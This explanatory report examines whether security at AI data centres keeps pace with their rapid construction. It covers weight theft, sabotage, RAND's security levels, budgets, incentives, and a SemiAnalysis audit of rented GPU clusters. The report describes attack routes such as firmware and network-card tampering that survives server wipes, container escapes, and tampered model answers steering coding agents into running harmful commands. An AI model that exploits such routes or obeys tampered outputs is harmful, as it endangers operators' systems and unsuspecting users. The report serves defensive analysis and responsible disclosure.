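# The Security of AI Data Centres and the Speed of Their Construction

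## What AI data centres hold, who wants it, and what keeping pace means

An AI data centre is a facility used mainly to train or run artificial-intelligence models on large numbers of linked accelerators, the specialised chips that do the models' arithmetic. The most valuable thing inside is usually a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Competitors, criminals and foreign governments all have reasons to want a copy. A hostile state might instead want to sabotage the model or disable the site.

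Companies are building AI data centres very quickly. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that estimates the size of large sites from satellite images and permits, was tracking 99 of them in late November 2026. Their combined capacity was 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Guards, network controls, staff vetting and equipment checks also take time to put in place. Whether these protections keep pace with construction depends on what the data centres hold, who is likely to attack them, and what "keeping pace" means.

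### Inside the building

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July, divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones: computing, storage, access and management.

The computing zone holds the accelerators. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from companies such as Nvidia, or custom chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's standard rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. The chips sit close together because they constantly exchange data, including corrections to the weights during training. One fast network joins the chips within a rack and another joins the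 racks, so that tens of thousands of chips work as a single machine. Meanwhile, the weights sit in memory beside the accelerators, so encrypting the stored copy does not protect the copy in use.

The storage zone holds the training data, the finished weights and the checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the operator saves during training so that work can resume after a failure. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at this scale breaks daily and sometimes hourly, and that one broken machine can halt a run that lasts weeks. Saving checkpoints often is therefore sensible, but each one is another copy of the weights that a thief could steal.

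Users' requests arrive through the access zone, where gateways pass them to the models and other machines move large datasets in and out. Administrators work through the management zone. Every server contains a management controller (BMC), a small processor that lets administrators restart the machine remotely, change its start-up settings and replace its firmware, the software stored in the hardware. Operators need these controllers because they have their own network and keep running when the server's operating system has crashed. This independence also makes them dangerous, because an intruder who takes over a controller works beneath the operating system and most of the security software, and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation.

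AI data centres also contain power and cooling equipment. Sites draw on the grid, their own gas turbines or both, usually with diesel generators in reserve. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries heat to water, and large chillers outside release that heat into the air. Operational technology (OT), the computers that control building systems, runs this equipment. The chillers are visible in satellite images, so an operator cannot count on keeping a large site's location secret.

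### Theft, sabotage and outage

The main targets of theft are the weights and checkpoints. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief who has the weights needs little else besides computing power to run the model and its architecture (the structure that the weights fill in), which the weights may themselves reveal. The owner's monitoring and usage limits no longer apply to the stolen copy. Whoever holds the copy can also strip out the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) warned in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights.

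The owner's one advantage is the size of the weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because they run to terabytes. Nobody can memorise them, and moving them out unnoticed is hard. The algorithms behind a model lack this protection. Thiergart observed that an important algorithm may be a few lines of code, which an engineer could memorise.

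Sabotage aims to stop the system from working correctly. It can target training data, weights, firmware or the accelerators themselves, and the resulting model may perform worse than it should or behave differently in some narrow situation. The damage can be slow and hard to notice. Guo and Tomlinson describe an accidental counterpart, silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns wrong results without raising an error. Deliberate interference could presumably hide among such faults. Thiergart argued that sabotage becomes more tempting as rivals draw level, since a country with equally good models gains less from stealing and more from slowing the other side down.

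An attacker can cause an outage by disabling the power supply, cooling, network links or buildings, without touching a computer that holds a model. The owner notices at once, but loses time and service. Encryption does not prevent a cooling failure, and protection against theft can even make outages worse. For example, RAND's strictest recommendations would forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault.

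Potential attackers range from hobbyists to states. IAPS names China and Russia as the most likely sophisticated attackers, and notes that Chinese state groups have stayed inside critical US networks for months or years before anyone found them. It also argues that companies will tend to spend less on protection than the public would want, because a company whose weights are stolen bears only part of the harm, while the rest falls on other firms and national security.

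### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of the subject now uses the scale from RAND's study. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a kind of attacker, and the levels are cumulative.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop | Some of the measures that RAND suggests |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
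| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Guarded buildings, weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output, no personal devices nearby, four independent layers |
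| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in the priority a state gives an operation. RAND associated SL4 with operations that a leading state can mount more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 with the handful that get its best people and tools. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5. It says an SL4 system "can likely" stop its attackers, but that one "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system does so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products. An industry task force co-led by Thiergart has since set out to make it possible.

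The attacker defines each level, and the measures in the right-hand column are an estimate of what it takes to stop that attacker. RAND warned that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its team listed 38 kinds of attack, asked experts which attackers could carry out each one, and placed each defence at the lowest level where the attack it blocks becomes feasible. A company could adopt every SL3 measure and still fall short because a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly protected machine. Extra strength elsewhere would not make up for that gap, since a thief needs only one route. Another company might reach SL3 by somewhat different means.

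The estimates are also much firmer for the lower levels. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but at the higher levels some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim to have reached SL4 therefore deserves more doubt than a claim to have reached SL2, even from an honest company. Few outsiders can check such claims. In May 2025 Thiergart put most leading AI companies between SL2 and SL3, with some much lower, but this was a personal estimate, and the companies had published nothing to confirm it.

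RAND's security levels cover only the theft of weights, so a site could in principle protect its weights to SL4 while a much weaker attacker could still disable its cooling.

### How fast companies are building

The capital spending of the four largest spenders is the clearest measure of the pace. The table compares their spending in 2025 with their plans for 2026 as of late October. The 2025 figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), an April survey of company accounts, and the 2026 plans come from a later edition of the same series (Fitzgerald, 2026).

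| Company | Spent in 2025 ($bn) | Planned for 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Total | 416.4 | 720–740 |

That is a rise of 73 to 78 per cent in one year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives matching plans and adds up to $88 billion from SpaceX, now the parent of the AI company xAI. Totals for 2025 vary more. *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026) gives about $410 billion, while *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of $359 billion, probably because the counts treat items such as leased equipment differently. The growth rate is similar on either count, since Bloomberg's own February forecast of $650 billion for 2026 implied a rise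 of about 80 per cent.

Not all of this money goes into AI data centres. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter. The split within Alphabet's technical spending matters more for security, because a poor decision about a building's layout can outlast several generations of the machines inside it. About 65 per cent went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of about six years, and 35 per cent on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to forty years.

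Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how short the schedule can be. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated record of the site drawn largely from satellite images, land clearing began on 28 February 2025 and the first cluster of about 110,000 accelerators was running by 19 October, less than eight months later. By 15 June 2026 the site could power about 946 megawatts of computing equipment. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that xAI took six months to build what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at their site. The six-month figure is for installed cooling, which comes before working computers, so the two accounts are compatible. The land already had a building on it, which must have helped.

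Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI site in Texas, should take around two years from the start of construction to reach its planned 1.2 gigawatts, which is closer to the norm for a very large project. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reported a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years across the sites in Epoch AI's data. These dates are estimates. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, the usual time for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network.

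Much of the security equipment also has to go in during those five months, while the site is crowded with workers. Abilene had around 3,000 workers from several organisations on site in July 2025, and Epoch AI remarks that vetting them all is hard. The site stays crowded after the first computers start running. At Colossus 2 in June 2026, the third building had half a roof, while computing power equivalent to more than a million of Nvidia's older H100 chips was already in place next door.

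### Three tests of keeping pace

The simplest test of whether security is keeping pace is whether spending on it grows as fast as spending on construction. Construction spending rose by about three quarters in a year, so a security budget that rose by a fifth would have fallen behind. The comparison is crude because a good design costs less per building when a company repeats it ten times, and some strong measures, such as giving fewer people access to the weights, are mainly inconvenient rather than expensive. Companies also seldom publish what they spend on security.

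To meet the timing test, controls must work before the equipment goes live, which is harder on a fast schedule. IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to get it. If a control is added late, nobody can confirm that the equipment was secure before then.

The most important test is whether a site can withstand the attackers it now attracts. RAND's security levels apply this test to theft by matching defences to specific kinds of attacker, and sabotage and outages need the same matching. The absence of known breaches is weak evidence of security because, according to RAND, most skilled, persistent intrusions by states go on for years before anyone discovers them. Independent audits, trial attacks by hired experts and real incidents are better evidence.

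A company can pass a test based on spending but fail one based on timing. Suppose it doubles its yearly construction budget from $10 billion to $20 billion and its security budget from $200 million to $400 million. Its new site starts operating in the eighth month, but the system that monitors the management network does not arrive until the eleventh. During those three months, an intruder could alter firmware unobserved, and the monitoring system may not reveal the change once it is running.

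Suppose instead that every control was ready in the eighth month and that together they met SL3, meaning they would stop a criminal syndicate. That is probably enough while the site rents its machines to small firms. In the twelfth month a leading AI company moves its newest model in, and a foreign intelligence service makes the site a priority. The guards and controls have not changed, but the site now fails on outcome because they are not enough to stop the new attacker.

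## Security's share of the construction budget

Comparing the growth of security spending with the growth of construction requires figures for both. Construction figures are plentiful. The most direct evidence on security spending comes from *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a report published in October 2025 by the Security Industry Association (SIA), a trade body for companies that make and install security equipment. The report puts physical security at 5 per cent or less of the building budget at many sites, and sometimes below 1 per cent when major companies build at scale.

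### Where the figures come from

Dunton drew on the views of data centre operators, equipment manufacturers and integrators (the firms that install and connect security systems). The percentages apparently do not come from a survey, and Dunton gives no sample size, company names or source for them. Security's share also varies within the report, from "5% or less" in the introduction to "hovering near 5%" in a later passage and only 1 to 1.5 per cent in a chart of a typical budget. The chart is labelled as illustrative in its title. Its other six items add up to 98.7 per cent, which leaves 1.3 per cent for security. According to a note, this is an older rule of thumb and many projects now need more.

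The association also has an interest in the answer, because its members earn more if operators conclude that they spend too little. Dunton is managing partner of a security firm, and several pages are advice to suppliers on winning data centre business. But suppliers do see what their customers order, so the percentages are best treated as informed trade estimates. They are good enough to show that physical security is a small part of the budget, but not whether its share is rising or falling.

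These figures cover only physical security, meaning fences, gates, cameras, door controls and alarms. They exclude network monitoring, encryption and staff vetting, which matter at least as much for protecting model weights but come out of other budgets.

### How haste creates gaps

Dunton's description of what goes wrong on site is more useful than the percentages. When a company opens a campus in phases, as xAI did at Colossus 2, guards have to keep construction workers out of the halls already in use without holding up the work, and emergencies are harder to handle. Integrators have days rather than weeks to bring each system into service. Some data centres open before their perimeter systems work, and their owners rely on temporary measures until they do. Those sites fail the timing test, though Dunton does not estimate how many there are or how long the delays last.

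Haste also encourages designers to reuse specifications, the documents that set out what contractors must install, from other industries or older data centres. The results include cameras mounted too high to capture a recognisable face, number-plate readers angled so that they cannot read plates, and doors with several card readers because no single reader accepts every tenant's badge. A badly placed camera still appears in the budget and inventory at full price, so even a generous security budget can buy weak protection.

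This is partly because the boom has drawn in architects, contractors and integrators who know shops or warehouses better than data centres. The association evidently still considers this a problem. *From Hot Aisles to Hyperscale, SIA Decodes Data Center Jargon* (Bosch, 2026) describes a guide, released in November, that introduces security installers to data centre equipment and vocabulary.

Mistakes are harder to catch when responsibility for security is split between contracts. Fences, gates and bollards usually fall under the construction contract, while cameras, door controls and alarms fall under the security contract. If nobody is responsible for making the two sets of equipment work together, a gate can meet its crash rating and still be impossible to supervise from the control room. Subcontractors may also substitute cheaper parts, and the owner may not notice until something fails,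 sometimes after the warranty has run out.

When a project runs over budget, managers look for savings in whatever they have not yet bought, and Dunton writes that security is often the first item to go. The cost tends to return later as repairs and retrofits. Dunton also says that data centres cut security less often than other industries do, because a cut can lead to a failed audit or a breach of compliance rules. The two claims are compatible, since security may be the easiest item to cut from a data centre's budget even if a retailer would cut it sooner. Dunton gives no figures for either claim.

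In *We're building the most critical infrastructure of our lifetimes*, an August 2026 opinion article in TechRadar, the chief executive of Acre Security, another supplier, similarly argues that established operators maintain their spending because of existing contracts and their own caution. The weak spot, in this view, is new private AI sites, where a developer can scale back physical security to meet a budget or deadline without anyone objecting. The article also contains no figures, but its claim is narrower than a complaint about the whole industry.

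### What a percentage can show

On a $10 billion project, 1 per cent is $100 million and 5 per cent is $500 million. Whether either sum is enough depends on the site and its likely attackers, neither of which can be inferred from the percentage.

It is also unclear whether the budget behind the percentage includes servers. Dunton refers to "overall build budgets", which could include them, but the chart covers only land, the building's shell, electrical systems, cooling, fire suppression and fitting out. On a $10 billion project, 1 to 5 per cent of the whole budget is $100 million to $500 million. If the project divides its money as Alphabet does, the building accounts for only $3.5 billion, and the same percentages come to $35 million to $175 million. Epoch AI's model of the yearly cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre does not help, because it separates the servers and network from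 the building but has no separate line for security.

Security's share of the budget can fall without protection becoming weaker. A company might spend $300 million on physical security for a $10 billion building, or 3 per cent. Its next building has the same fences, doors and cameras, but costs $15 billion because denser racks require more electrical equipment and liquid cooling. Security's share falls to 2 per cent, although the second building is no easier to break into.

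Security's share of the budget also depends on the size of the site. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026), based on interviews with industry experts, describes security costs as rising in steps. A gatehouse needs a guard around the clock whether the site draws 30 megawatts or 80, and the cost jumps only when the site needs another guard post. A single large building may save little, because it has a longer perimeter and more entrances. Campuses save more, because several buildings share gatehouses, patrols and a control room. Major companies building at scale are the most likely to have such campuses, so at least some of Dunton's figures below 1 per cent may reflect efficiency.

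Construction budgets also leave out most of the cost of guarding a site. KPMG's figures imply that an ordinary 30-megawatt cloud site spends roughly $0.6 million to $1.3 million a year on security. In the firm's European sample, building such a site costs about $200 million to $255 million, excluding the owner's equipment and the tenant's fit-out. One per cent of that is $2 million to $2.6 million, which would cover one and a half to four years of guards and monitoring. Over a building's life, an operator could spend far more on security staff than on the initial security equipment. KPMG excluded AI sites from the benchmark, so these sums show only how the two kinds of spending compare.

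The Security Industry Association's later *Data Center Security Principles* recommends that formal risk assessments guide spending, with stronger protection where the risk is higher. It does not set a target share of the budget for security.

### The cost of adding security later

Under the same principles, security staff should take part before the company buys land or signs a lease, because some decisions are nearly impossible to reverse. An owner cannot move a finished building further from a public road, and a building with no room for a second checkpoint may never get one. Smaller errors can be fixed at a cost, such as the misplaced cable routes and equipment rooms that Dunton says contractors have to redo.

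A working site also has to stay open during the changes. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. At the prices and usage it assumes, electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that, so most of the cost, more than $20 million a day, continues when the machines are off. Closing a tenth of the site for ten days to install new doors and cabling would therefore waste more than $20 million, on top of the price of the work. This gives the owner a strong reason to postpone the improvement.

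Acre's chief executive calls retrofitting a live site "far costlier" than designing protection in, and few people in the industry seem to disagree. Neither that article nor Dunton's report estimates the difference, which must vary widely. Replacing a badge reader is a small job, but Harris and Harris (2025) argue in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study from the consultancy Gladstone AI, that security against foreign states "can't be bolted on later" because chip designs and essential infrastructure take years to change.

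### The argument that companies spend too little

If late security costs so much more, a company acting in its own interest should build it in early. IAPS, whose study drew on 21 experts, nevertheless expects private companies to underinvest. With its unstated step filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A breach at an AI data centre harms others besides the owner, including competitors and the country's security.
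2. The owner does not pay for that wider harm.
3. A company buys protection only as long as it expects to save at least as much as it spends.
4. It therefore stops buying before the public would want it to.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of companies that deploy AI, includes a formula for the gap between a company's expected loss from a breach and society's. If a breach has probability *p* and would cost the company *L*, the company's expected loss is *p* × *L*. Society's is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*, where *e* is the harm to outsiders as a multiple of the company's own. Suppose a breach would cost a company $1 billion and outsiders $2 billion, so that *e* is 2, and a new control costing $30 million a year would lower the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points. The control would reduce the company's expected losses by $20 million a year, so the company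 would turn it down, even though it would reduce society's by $60 million, twice its cost.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and the first premise is well supported for ordinary breaches. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with weaker defences, gives the examples of thieves using leaked passwords to enter people's other accounts and selling stolen card details. For AI weights, the outside harm is a forecast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there had been no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on a value, *e*, that nobody can yet estimate from experience.

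The second premise depends on the law. Fines, liability or conditions on government contracts can make a company pay for harm to others. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Regulators and industry bodies had set them up because they believed market forces alone produced too little protection. The reasoning for chemical plants was close to IAPS's, since more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site. The study is good evidence that officials have found the argument persuasive before, but weaker evidence about AI companies, because the researchers had little public data on how secure the regulated firms became and interviewed few current employees of AI companies.

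Competition may matter more than outside harm. Mitch and colleagues note that companies racing to build better models may see security as a costly delay, especially if they suspect that rivals are doing without it. A former OpenAI researcher, speaking to Harris and Harris, guessed that executives know foreign spies have probably got in, but expect to suffer little for poor security and a great deal for falling behind. The researcher had no direct knowledge of the executives' thinking. If the guess is right, a company expects to lose much less from a breach than from delay, and would underinvest in security even if *e* were zero.

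There is also an economic argument that some security spending is too high. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers choose the target with the highest expected value, so a company that strengthens its defences partly diverts attackers to others. The company gains from this but society does not, so companies spend too much on private defence. The paper also argues, by analogy rather than from the model, that they spend too little on shared defence, such as combining warning signs from several organisations. How far this applies to AI data centres depends on whether an attacker has a good alternative target. A criminal looking for computing power can try another site, but a state that wants one particular company's model has no such alternative, and IAPS is most worried about pressure from that kind of attacker.

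The two arguments lead to the same conclusion about shared defence. IAPS gives the example of OpenAI, which did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. Reporting it might have helped other companies recognise the same methods, but OpenAI would have borne the embarrassment. IAPS also cautions against relying on money alone, because foreign attackers often breach high-security government systems too, even though governments have every reason to care about national security.

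### Reasons to spend

Companies have their own reasons to protect AI data centres, most obviously the model weights stored there. A leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and its owner earns money partly because nobody else has it. Mitch and colleagues cite this motive, along with reputation, as the main argument against government intervention. They add that several leading companies have published security commitments and have the money to carry them out. However, these commitments are voluntary. A company whose weights are stolen also keeps its own copy and loses only exclusive possession, which may be worth less if a better model is about to replace the stolen one.

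Customers can demand protection in their contracts, and large technology companies can set the requirements for their own sites. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported in April that owners, many of them technology giants, had largely decided what physical security their facilities needed. Smaller customers have less influence and less information. IAPS wants a common standard partly so that companies can show customers, insurers and investors how secure they are, which is hard to do convincingly today.

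Insurers and lenders have large sums at risk. KPMG expects the concentration of expensive equipment at AI sites to complicate insurance. It says insurers may raise premiums or exclude some losses. Owners would save money if insurers charged less for better security, and they would have to bear any excluded losses themselves. Bloomberg Government counted more than $178 billion of credit deals for data centres in 2025. Lenders have good reason to ask whether a fire or an intruder could stop the income that repays these loans.

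These motives are much stronger for outages than for theft. When a site goes down, customers complain, the insurer may have to pay and the lender worries about the next instalment. But a spy can copy the weights without damaging the building or servers or interrupting loan payments, and customers may never find out. Subtle sabotage can also go unnoticed for months. IAPS's argument is therefore less convincing for power, cooling and ordinary break-ins, where companies have good reason to protect themselves, than for covert attacks by states, where others bear much of the harm and commercial pressures are weak.

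### Whether anyone has measured the gap

*AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, published by SecurityWeek in July 2026, describes Lava Labs' list of the ten most serious security risks in AI infrastructure. Tampering with firmware and hardware comes first, followed by weaknesses in the networks that connect the accelerators and poor separation between customers. Slow repair of known flaws comes last. Lava Labs rated each risk for likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection.

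None of this shows whether construction is getting ahead of security. That would take evidence about both over time, such as the share of new sites that opened with working security controls in 2024 and in 2026. SecurityWeek's account has no count of sites, no spending figures and no dates for when controls were installed. It does explain why older designs may not suit AI. For instance, operators may pass a machine from one customer to another even though the equipment was originally meant for people who trusted each other. That is a good reason to expect problems in a data centre built quickly, but the same problems could occur in one built slowly. Inspections of working clusters are better evidence than a ranked list of predicted faults, and an audit of rented clusters has found such faults.

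Surveys show that companies are interested in security. 3BL Media's *Security Has Become the Defining Challenge for Data Center Supply Chains* (October 2026) summarised research for the logistics company DP World, in which 67 per cent of data centre executives reported cybersecurity incidents during 2025. Fifty-seven per cent of organisations were adding cybersecurity measures and 49 per cent were strengthening physical security. The survey concerned supply chains, so the incidents were not necessarily break-ins at data centres, and the 49 per cent could include companies that made only minor improvements. Bloomberg Government found a similar rise in interest. Salute, which provides services to most data centre operators, described "an incredible uptick" in enquiries about security in the spring of 2026, just after drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf. However, Salute sells these services,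 and the enquiries may not have led to purchases.

Operators' own figures would be much better evidence, but none have turned up for either physical or cyber security. The DP World summary and Bloomberg Government's article contain none, KPMG's benchmark combines anonymous estimates, and Amazon's cloud division declined to comment to Bloomberg Government. Company filings may hold more detail. Even two years of one large operator's spending on guards, security equipment and cybersecurity would be useful, if the company also gave its construction spending for the same sites and said whether that included the servers.

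## Shared facilities: an audit of rented GPU clusters

Operators do not publish their security spending, but a customer who rents their machines can check some of the results. SemiAnalysis did so in 2026 while preparing ClusterMAX 3.0, the latest edition of its ratings of companies that rent out GPUs. Most of these companies are neoclouds, newer cloud firms whose main business is renting out accelerators. Their customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as banks, universities and small start-ups, and several customers often share the same equipment. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes providers whose customers could see information about one another. At one provider, a customer could have run programs on another customer's machines.

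### How the audit worked

The tests ran from April to July 2026, and the article appeared on 30 August. Twenty-five providers gave SemiAnalysis a total of 32 clusters to test in depth. The team logged in as any tenant would, compared the installed software with the oldest versions that have no known serious flaws, and checked what else it could see or reach. A customer cannot see some things, such as how a provider manages its firmware, so the team also interviewed providers and their customers.

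In earlier editions, SemiAnalysis mostly checked whether software was up to date. This time it carried out full security audits for free. The team looked only for weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years, and used AI models with their normal safety restrictions in place. The providers or a moderately skilled attacker could therefore have found the same faults.

Nanos and colleagues told every provider what they had found, how to reproduce it and how to fix it, and allowed 90 days for repairs before publishing. When a provider was slow or hostile, they told its customers and investors. No deadline expired, but the team did not retest every repair, so the only evidence for some is the provider's written confirmation.

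### How providers keep customers apart

Tenant isolation is the set of controls that stop one customer from seeing or affecting another on shared equipment. A rented cluster needs these controls in several places.

| Layer | What keeps customers apart | What a failure can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Limits that the host's operating system places on each program | The host machine and other customers' programs on it |
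| Virtual machine | Software that divides one computer into several | Neighbouring virtual machines |
| Front network | A private virtual network for each customer | Other customers' servers and internal services |
| Accelerator network | Partition keys, which define groups of machines | The names of other customers' machines, and possibly a route to them |
| Storage | Permissions on each volume, and a separate network | Training data, checkpoints and weights |
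| Monitoring | Access keys limited to one customer's records | Customers' identities, projects and activity |

A container packages a program with the files it needs. All the containers on a machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core, or in the software that starts containers, can let a program escape onto the host. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own operating system, so virtual machines on the same host share much less software and are harder to escape. Nanos and colleagues consider virtual machines safer than containers but still risky as the only barrier.

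The front network connects the cluster to the internet, and the accelerator network links the GPUs to one another. Many clusters use InfiniBand, a fast networking technology, for the accelerator network. InfiniBand separates customers with partition keys, which let two machines communicate only if they belong to the same partition. Other keys stop a customer's machine from changing the network's settings or its directory of connected devices.

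Nanos and colleagues call a design bad when a single mistake immediately exposes one customer to another. The mistake can be as small as a missed update. Several providers had not installed Nvidia's fix for a container software flaw that had been public since 2025. At those providers, the team used the flaw to get out of a container and take full control of the virtual machine around it. The virtual machine still separated the team from other customers, and the team did not try to break out of it. On a platform that relied on containers alone, the same missed update would have immediately exposed other customers.

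Suppose each layer contains a usable mistake 5 per cent of the time. Adding a second layer that fails independently of the first would cut customers' exposure from 5 per cent of the time to 0.25 per cent, a twentyfold reduction. Real layers are not independent, because the same overworked team often maintains both and a provider that neglects one set of updates probably neglects others. The true benefit is therefore smaller, though probably still large.

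### Three failures of isolation

One provider ran several customers' work through a shared control system, Kubernetes, which assigns programs to machines. The free version of a product called vCluster gave each customer what looked like a private control system, but their programs still ran on the same machines. The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, the rules meant to block traffic between customers did not work, and a management service on every machine could be reached from the public internet.

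None of these faults was unusual, but together they gave the team three possible routes to other customers' credentials and machines. The team built a working demonstration of one route in an afternoon. To avoid touching a real customer, it asked the provider for a second account and used the first to run a program there. The provider fixed the problem after months of reminders, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following the software's instructions. *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), the response from vCluster's maker, blames the provider for ignoring the software's documentation. The maker has an obvious interest in that explanation, but Nanos and colleagues had reached the same conclusion.

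The possible harm extended beyond the provider's customers. One customer sold access to open AI models, partly through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many suppliers. An intruder could have read those requests and perhaps altered the answers. Some people let coding agents run commands without approval, so an altered answer could have led an agent to run a harmful command on the computer of a user who may never have heard of the cluster provider. There is no sign that anyone did this.

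At another provider, the weak point was the monitoring dashboard, which showed SemiAnalysis its own four machines and, by mistake, one belonging to somebody else. After the provider corrected the display, the team discovered that the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every customer's records, so only the display kept customers' data separate. The records covered each customer's GPU utilisation, storage use, project names and the number of requests its models were serving. The customers included banks, telecommunications companies, AI research institutions and the intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies. The provider closed the gap within a week.

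These records would help a spy even though they did not include model weights or file contents. They showed which organisations were on the cluster, which of them were running large jobs and the names of some of their projects. A careful attacker would otherwise have to spend time and risk detection to find this out.

The third kind of failure involved InfiniBand partitions at two providers. The first provider had created a new partition but left the default one active, and had also failed to secure the network's directory. An ordinary diagnostic tool listed 532 endpoints, with names that identified other customers. The team stopped there and told the provider what to change. This test apparently took place in November 2025, before the main round. After SemiAnalysis first published the result, the provider's marketing staff twice asked it to remove or reword the sentence about visible endpoints,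 because the sentence might harm the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence and corrected the month of the test.

At the second provider, the team's four machines were correctly assigned to an isolated partition, but also to the default partition, which contained every machine on the network. The team could see 80 machines, yet its own four could not communicate properly with one another. The provider had also not set the key that prevents unauthorised changes to network devices. It said that the cluster was still being commissioned and that it had left out the key in its rush to hand over the machines.

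That explanation is the most direct evidence in the audit that haste caused a security fault. The cluster fails the timing test because a customer was using the machines before an essential control was in place. But this is only one case, and the customer was a reviewer, so the provider might have finished the work before admitting a paying tenant. It might also have used haste as an excuse. Providers are under pressure to deliver quickly to other customers too. In theCUBE's interview *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, Nanos described rapid delivery as non-negotiable for neoclouds' finances.

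The figures of 532 and 80 are not counts of breached machines. Seeing a machine's name on a network requires far less access than reading its memory, and the team did not try to gain more access.

### The computer inside the network card

A provider that rents out a server can wipe the disk and reinstall the operating system between customers. This removes most of what the previous customer left behind, but it does not necessarily clean the network card, because some network cards are computers themselves.

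Nvidia's BlueField cards, for example, have their own processor, memory, operating system and management port. Providers use them to run firewalls and the rules that separate customers' traffic. In principle, a customer with full control of the server cannot change these rules, because they run on a different computer. But the card's default settings treat the server's administrator as trusted and give them access to the card. This makes sense for a company that owns its servers, but in a rented cluster the administrator is often the customer, whom the card is supposed to restrict.

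A customer could alter the software on a server's network card and then return the server. When the provider wipes the disk, the altered software survives because it is stored on the card. The next customer receives a freshly installed server whose traffic passes through the altered card, and a security scan of the server may find nothing wrong. Management controllers pose a similar problem.

The remedy is to use Nvidia's stricter mode, which closes the server's access to the card, and to reinstall the card's software and firmware between customers. Providers earn nothing from the machines during the reinstall, and the market gives them little reason to wait. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported in September that the supply of GPUs to rent had "gone to zero".

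The evidence is thin. SemiAnalysis had checked only a handful of providers for open access to the BlueField card and found it on at least one server. It did not report finding any altered cards. The risk could still be widespread, because any neocloud that follows Nvidia's reference design will have these cards.

### How far the findings reach

The audit covers 25 providers, about an eighth of the 209 that SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) tracked in November 2025. It includes only providers that agreed to lend a cluster. Companies that expect to do badly probably refuse, which would make the sample look better than the market. On the other hand, a provider may assemble a test cluster in a hurry and take more care with one for a large customer, which would make the sample look worse. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

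The title claims that "most" neoclouds are poor at security, but the article does not say how many of the 25 had each fault. It describes one provider with the outdated control system, one with the monitoring key and two with the wrong partitions, and says "multiple" providers had the container flaw. This is enough to show that some companies with important customers have serious, elementary faults, but not to estimate how common those faults are.

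SemiAnalysis also sells research about these companies, and a provocative article helps to advertise its ratings, which is a reason for caution about the article's tone and choice of examples. This matters less for the individual findings, because the affected providers made repairs rather than disputing them. The team also published results that went against its own expectations, described below, which makes it more credible.

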